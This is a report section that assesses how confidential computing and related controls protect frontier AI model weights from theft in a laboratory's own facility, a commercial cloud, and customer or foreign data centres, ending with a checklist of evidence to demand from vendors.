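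## Assessing three deployments of a frontier model

The same protected server gives a laboratory very different security depending on who owns it, who guards the building and whose laws apply there. Three deployments cover most of the range: the laboratory's own guarded facility, a large commercial cloud, and a data centre on a customer's premises or in another country. Each faces four kinds of attacker:

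- A remote intruder has taken over the host's software through the network but cannot touch the server.
- An insider with rack access, such as a technician, can open the server and may have an accomplice who controls the host.
- A state that controls the site can send in its own people, by force or by court order, and give them as much time as they need.
- A state that has compromised a supplier holds a chip maker's signing keys, knows of a planted flaw or has modified the hardware.

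### What laboratories have said and deployed

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both backed confidential computing for accelerators in May 2024. According to elsiejang1, OpenAI put it first in a list of measures for securing AI infrastructure. Google DeepMind's safety framework included TPUs with confidential computing in its highest security level, which roughly matches SL5. In October 2025, a Google representative told a workshop that TPUs did not yet have the feature and that more customer demand might lead the company to plan for it. Google Cloud did offer NVIDIA GPUs with it. Anthropic's main contribution is the June 2025 design with Pattern Labs for releasing keys to verified machines. These documents set goals or describe designs, but do not show that any company runs its best model with confidential computing.

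Frontier models have spread to other companies' servers. By November 2025, Anthropic had partnerships with all three major cloud providers and was using Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's chips. One of those cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to models through its Bedrock service. On December 1, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its frontier models were available on Bedrock and had grown faster than any other provider's.

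The next day, Claude became available in customers' own data centres for the first time, as Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) explains. Customers get it through AI Factories, a product that AWS introduced in December 2025. The customer provides the space and power, and AWS installs and runs the servers, which use NVIDIA GPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are coming to AI Factories too.

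Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as available, with the more capable Claude Fable in a limited number of regions. He writes that the Turkish bank Akbank is already using the service, but Amazon names Akbank only among organisations "looking to" bring Claude on-premises, so it is unclear whether any customer is running it yet.

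Amazon says that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic". According to Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, Amazon also credits Nitro v7, the newest version of the hardware that isolates customers on its servers, as one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found no information about who owns the weights at these sites and no independent check of Amazon's promise that its operators have no access.

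### Protecting users' data is a different task

Much of what companies sell as confidential AI protects the customer's data, not the model. In September 2026, the Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer dedicated servers. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider should be able to see the customer's data. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak that data. Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing also aim to protect users.

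elsiejang1 calls weight security and user privacy "two sides of the same design". They can share the same hardware, but a service can succeed at one and fail at the other:

| | Protecting users' data | Protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the attestation report | The customer | The laboratory's KMS |
| Who has to be kept out | The AI company and the cloud provider | The cloud provider, the site's owner and most of the laboratory's staff |
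| Loss from a brief break-in on one server | The requests on that server at the time | Possibly the whole model |
| After the operator fixes the flaw | New requests are safe again | The thief still has the model |

A company could protect every conversation in this way while leaving its weights unencrypted on a research cluster. Protecting conversations can also conflict with protecting weights. To catch weights hidden in ordinary answers, a laboratory may want to replay users' requests on a second server. If nobody is allowed to see those requests, the second server needs the same protection as the first.

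Amazon's promise about AI Factories mainly concerns users' data. AWS says its staff cannot read customers' memory, which protects customers from Amazon. Anthropic needs its model weights protected from the customers, who own the building.

### A laboratory's own guarded facility

In its own building, a laboratory can combine all the defences. It selects the chips, runs the host and the KMS, chooses the guards and limits outgoing data. Confidential computing here mainly protects the weights from the laboratory's own administrators and from anyone who steals their accounts.

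The judgements in the following table, and in the tables for the other two deployments, are inferences from published attacks and vendors' documents, not test results.

| Attacker | What confidential computing adds | What breaks it | Control that has to do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | A lot: controlling the host no longer gives access to the weights | A secret flaw like BreakFAST, or a bug in the enclave program | An isolated network and a cap on outgoing data |
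| Insider with rack access | Some: reading memory takes special equipment | An interposer such as DDRop | A two-person rule, and inspection before the KMS releases a key |
| State that controls the site | Little, apart from a fast way to make the weights unreadable | Unlimited physical access | Choice of country, and a rehearsed shutdown |
| State that has compromised a supplier | Little: a rigged chip can still produce valid reports | Stolen signing keys or a planted flaw | Choosing servers at random, and network equipment from other makers |

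The laboratory is strongest against a remote intruder because someone who uses an undisclosed flaw to read the weights must still get them past the cap on outbound data. The cap helps only if the encrypted weights file is also behind it.

The KMS can guard against a technician with an interposer by withholding the key after a shutdown until two people have inspected the machine. A laboratory can enforce this rule if it runs both the building and the KMS, but one that rents its servers has to persuade the provider to follow it.

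The state that controls the site is normally the laboratory's own government, and the laboratory may decide not to defend against it. If the laboratory does want to defend against its government, or against a foreign power that might seize the building, it can have the GPUs overwrite their memory, which takes milliseconds. People will take much longer to decide to do this, so the laboratory should settle in advance who can give the order.

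The laboratory's facility is often also where it trains its models, so it may hold the most unprotected copies, such as checkpoints.

With all these controls in place, an OC4 operation would probably have a better chance of recruiting employees than of defeating the chips, while an OC5 operation would have the resources to try both.

### A large commercial cloud

In a commercial cloud, the provider runs the hosts and guards the building. Without confidential computing, the provider's administrators could copy the weights, so using it removes more people from the trusted group here than in the laboratory's own facility.

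| Attacker | What confidential computing adds | What breaks it | Control that has to do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | A lot: a break-in at the provider does not by itself expose the weights | A secret flaw, or an edited access policy in the provider's KMS | A separate KMS that rejects old firmware |
| Insider with rack access | Some: the provider's technicians cannot simply copy the memory | An interposer on one of the laboratory's listed servers | The provider's guards, staff vetting and repair procedures |
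| State that controls the site | Little: a court order can give its experts access to the hardware | Interposers, or secrets extracted from the chip | Choice of country and provider |
| State that has compromised a supplier | Little, especially if the provider also designs the chips | A backdoor, or a false entry in the list of accepted firmware | A KMS on another maker's hardware, and outside review |

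A laboratory that relies on AWS's Nitro System has to trust Amazon's hardware and hypervisor, but Amazon has published more evidence for its security claims than most providers have. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) cites NCC Group's 2023 review, which supported those claims, and describes the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon launched in 2026 with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. The proof covers unauthorised flows of information between virtual machines, among other properties. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes this work as formal verification of the hypervisor.

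A proof of this kind is strong evidence of protection against flaws like the KVM bug, which let an ordinary customer read a host's memory. It is much weaker evidence of protection against physical attacks, because it has to assume that the hardware behaves as the mathematical model describes. An interposer that drops writes to memory violates that assumption. Wilson says that Nitro's security chip protects against physical attacks, but he does not specify which ones in his slides.

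Protection also depends on the choice of accelerator. From public documentation, elsiejang1 concluded that only NVIDIA's accelerators had built-in confidential computing, and noted that TPUs and Trainium lacked on-chip memory encryption. But the H100 does not encrypt its HBM either, so memory encryption is a poor test. NVIDIA's clearer advantage is that its GPUs control access to their own memory and sign their own attestation reports. For accelerators without such features, Anthropic and Pattern Labs describe a fallback that connects the accelerator to a protected CPU, but they admit that it is not completely secure.

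A service with millions of users cannot realistically impose a tight cap on outgoing data, so the laboratory has to rely more on keeping intruders out of the CVM and detecting unusual traffic.

### A customer's premises or a data centre abroad

NVIDIA makes its strongest claim about this kind of deployment. Its *What Is Confidential Computing?* says model owners get cryptographic assurance that their weights are protected "even on infrastructure they do not own". But NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks, which the owner of the building is best placed to carry out.

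| Attacker | What confidential computing adds | What breaks it | Control that has to do most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | A lot, as in a commercial cloud | A secret flaw, reached through the customer's network or the management link | Fast updates, and separation from the customer's other systems |
| Insider with rack access | Some | An interposer, perhaps with help from the customer's guards | Locked racks and tamper sensors that the customer cannot reset |
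| State that controls the site | Very little | Interposers, specialist chip laboratories and plenty of time | Keeping the most valuable models elsewhere |
| State that has compromised a supplier | Little, and local customs officers may also handle the equipment | Hardware modified on arrival | Inspection after delivery, and choosing servers at random |

AWS keeps some control over AI Factories. Only its own staff may operate the infrastructure, and each site stays connected to a "parent" AWS region, through which customers manage it. That connection could help AWS install updates quickly and notice if a server disappears, but it is also another route an intruder might use.

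Other features that attract customers could make the weights less safe. AWS can agree to rules on the nationality or security clearance of local personnel, which a government worried about its citizens' data will see as a safeguard. But if a laboratory is worried about that government, the rules could mean that people the government has vetted, and may have recruited, work on the servers. AWS also allows installation in leased space, which gives the landlord possible access, and lets several organisations share one site.

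The building may be compromised before the servers arrive. AWS estimates that installation takes three to six months after the customer hands over a finished data centre. In the 1980s, American inspectors found that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of the new US embassy in Moscow. A host state could similarly hide cameras or alter access points before AWS takes over the rooms.

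A cap on outgoing traffic does little against a state that controls the site. Once its experts can read the weights, they can carry them out on a drive or connect their own cable. A guard's report or an alarm may never reach the laboratory if the state controls the guards too. The laboratory can refuse to release more keys after losing contact with the site, but this does not erase weights already in memory.

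Cornelißen raises a different legal worry, that US law could give American authorities access to data that AWS controls in a European customer's building. The legal risk to Anthropic's weights comes instead from the host country's government, which can order the customer to let it into the building.

US policy may increase the number of such sites. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exporting the whole American "AI technology stack", including hardware and models, to allied countries. elsiejang1 expects that US cloud companies will therefore run data centres in partner countries, where local employees and governments pose further threats. TechRepublic's *AWS re:Invent Day 2* reports that HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, an early AI Factories customer, is building a site with up to 150,000 AI chips. HUMAIN's agreement with AWS came a year before AWS offered Claude on-premises.

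The best defence in such places is to limit which models are deployed there. AWS and Anthropic already decide which models are available in each country, and they restrict Fable more than the others. Whatever their reasons, this reduces what a hostile state could steal.

### Why every extra site adds risk

elsiejang1 writes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. The total risk is higher than that of the weakest site, because a thief needs to succeed only once. If site *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of losing the weights in a year, and the sites' risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

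$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

Suppose the laboratory's own facility has a 2% risk and ten customer sites with the same model have a 5% risk each. These invented figures give a total risk of 41%. Halving the risk at the laboratory's facility would barely change that total, whereas keeping the model off the customer sites would reduce it to 2%.

In practice the risks are not independent, because one secret flaw in a widely used processor could expose many sites at once.

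### Where experts disagree

RAND's experts and the chip makers are the most positive about confidential computing. RAND called it "a strategic next step toward improving model weight security". NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that a model's owner, the company running the servers and the customer supplying the data all have reasons to distrust one another. Attestation and controlled key release reduce how much the owner has to trust the other two.

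This argument is convincing for software attacks, which are the easiest for most people at a cloud company to attempt. NVIDIA also lists what the architecture does not cover, including flaws in the application and the security of networks and storage outside the protected area.

The SL5 Task Force's draft treats confidential computing as a necessary layer with gaps that guarded rooms, supplier checks and traffic limits have to cover. The Institute for Security and Technology wants US laboratories to be able to implement SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A laboratory could install many of the controls in that time, but it would have to request better tamper protection inside the chips years earlier.

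Researchers who attack TEEs doubt them most when the operator is hostile. Schneier on Security accepts that TEE.fail needs physical access but argues that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand it. Rob Stubbs, a reader, replied in the comments that TEEs mainly protect data from malicious software and prove what is running. In his view, protecting a whole system from physical attack takes anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules.

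Stubbs's argument fits a laboratory's own facility, where guards can keep attackers away from the memory modules. It is much less reassuring on a customer's premises, where the guards may work for the attacker. Vendors who advertise protection on other people's infrastructure can fairly be held to the stricter test that Schneier applies.

Some sceptics go further and doubt that anyone can protect a regularly used file from a determined state for even two years. They argue that companies will reject the measures most likely to work, such as complete network isolation and strict control of suppliers. Companies may then adopt weaker measures and treat them as equivalent.

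RAND's 2026 finding that SL5 facilities are feasible only partly answers the question, because it does not cover a public service. The sceptics' prediction about what companies will adopt looks plausible so far, because AWS began offering frontier models in customers' buildings nine months after the first SL5 draft.

The disagreement is partly about how long protection has to last. A defence that delays theft by a year may be enough for a model its maker will soon replace, but not for one whose dangerous abilities will still matter in ten years. Public evidence cannot show how often the most capable states steal model weights, because an intelligence service that did so would probably keep the theft secret.

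### Evidence to demand before accepting a claim

Wilson calls security claims without assurance "veneer security". An assessor should ask for evidence from the actual deployment, because a demonstration may leave out the hard part. For example, the Weight Custody Manifest, from the company OPAQUE, is an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips.

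A claim to protect weights from states should come with at least the following:

1. **A threat model for the site.** It should name the attackers that the deployment is meant to stop and, for each attack that the chip makers exclude, the control that covers it.
2. **Attestation reports from production servers.** The assessor should verify them independently and try to obtain a key with a retired release, old firmware, debugging turned on, an unlisted chip and a GPU report from another machine. The KMS should refuse every time.
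3. **Update records.** For recent flaws such as Mior and Skyfall, these should show when the last server received the fix and when the KMS began rejecting older firmware.
4. **Outside reviews of the current product.** NCC Group reviewed Nitro three years before Amazon offered Claude on-premises with Nitro v7, so its report cannot settle whether the new arrangement is safe.
5. **A staged tampering test.** Someone authorised by the laboratory opens a server without warning the staff. The test should measure how long they take to notice and whether the KMS withholds the key.
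6. **A staged theft.** The assessor tries to send out a dummy file as large as the compressed weights, and separately a dummy 32-byte key. The first test measures the cap and the monitoring, and the second shows what the cap cannot stop.
7. **A list of every copy of the weights.** It should include backups and checkpoints, and identify everyone who can read a copy, approve new code or change the key policy, particularly anyone who can do so alone.
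8. **A plan for losing the site.** It should say which governments can order entry, how the laboratory would find out if staff were forbidden to tell it, and who can shut the servers down from elsewhere.
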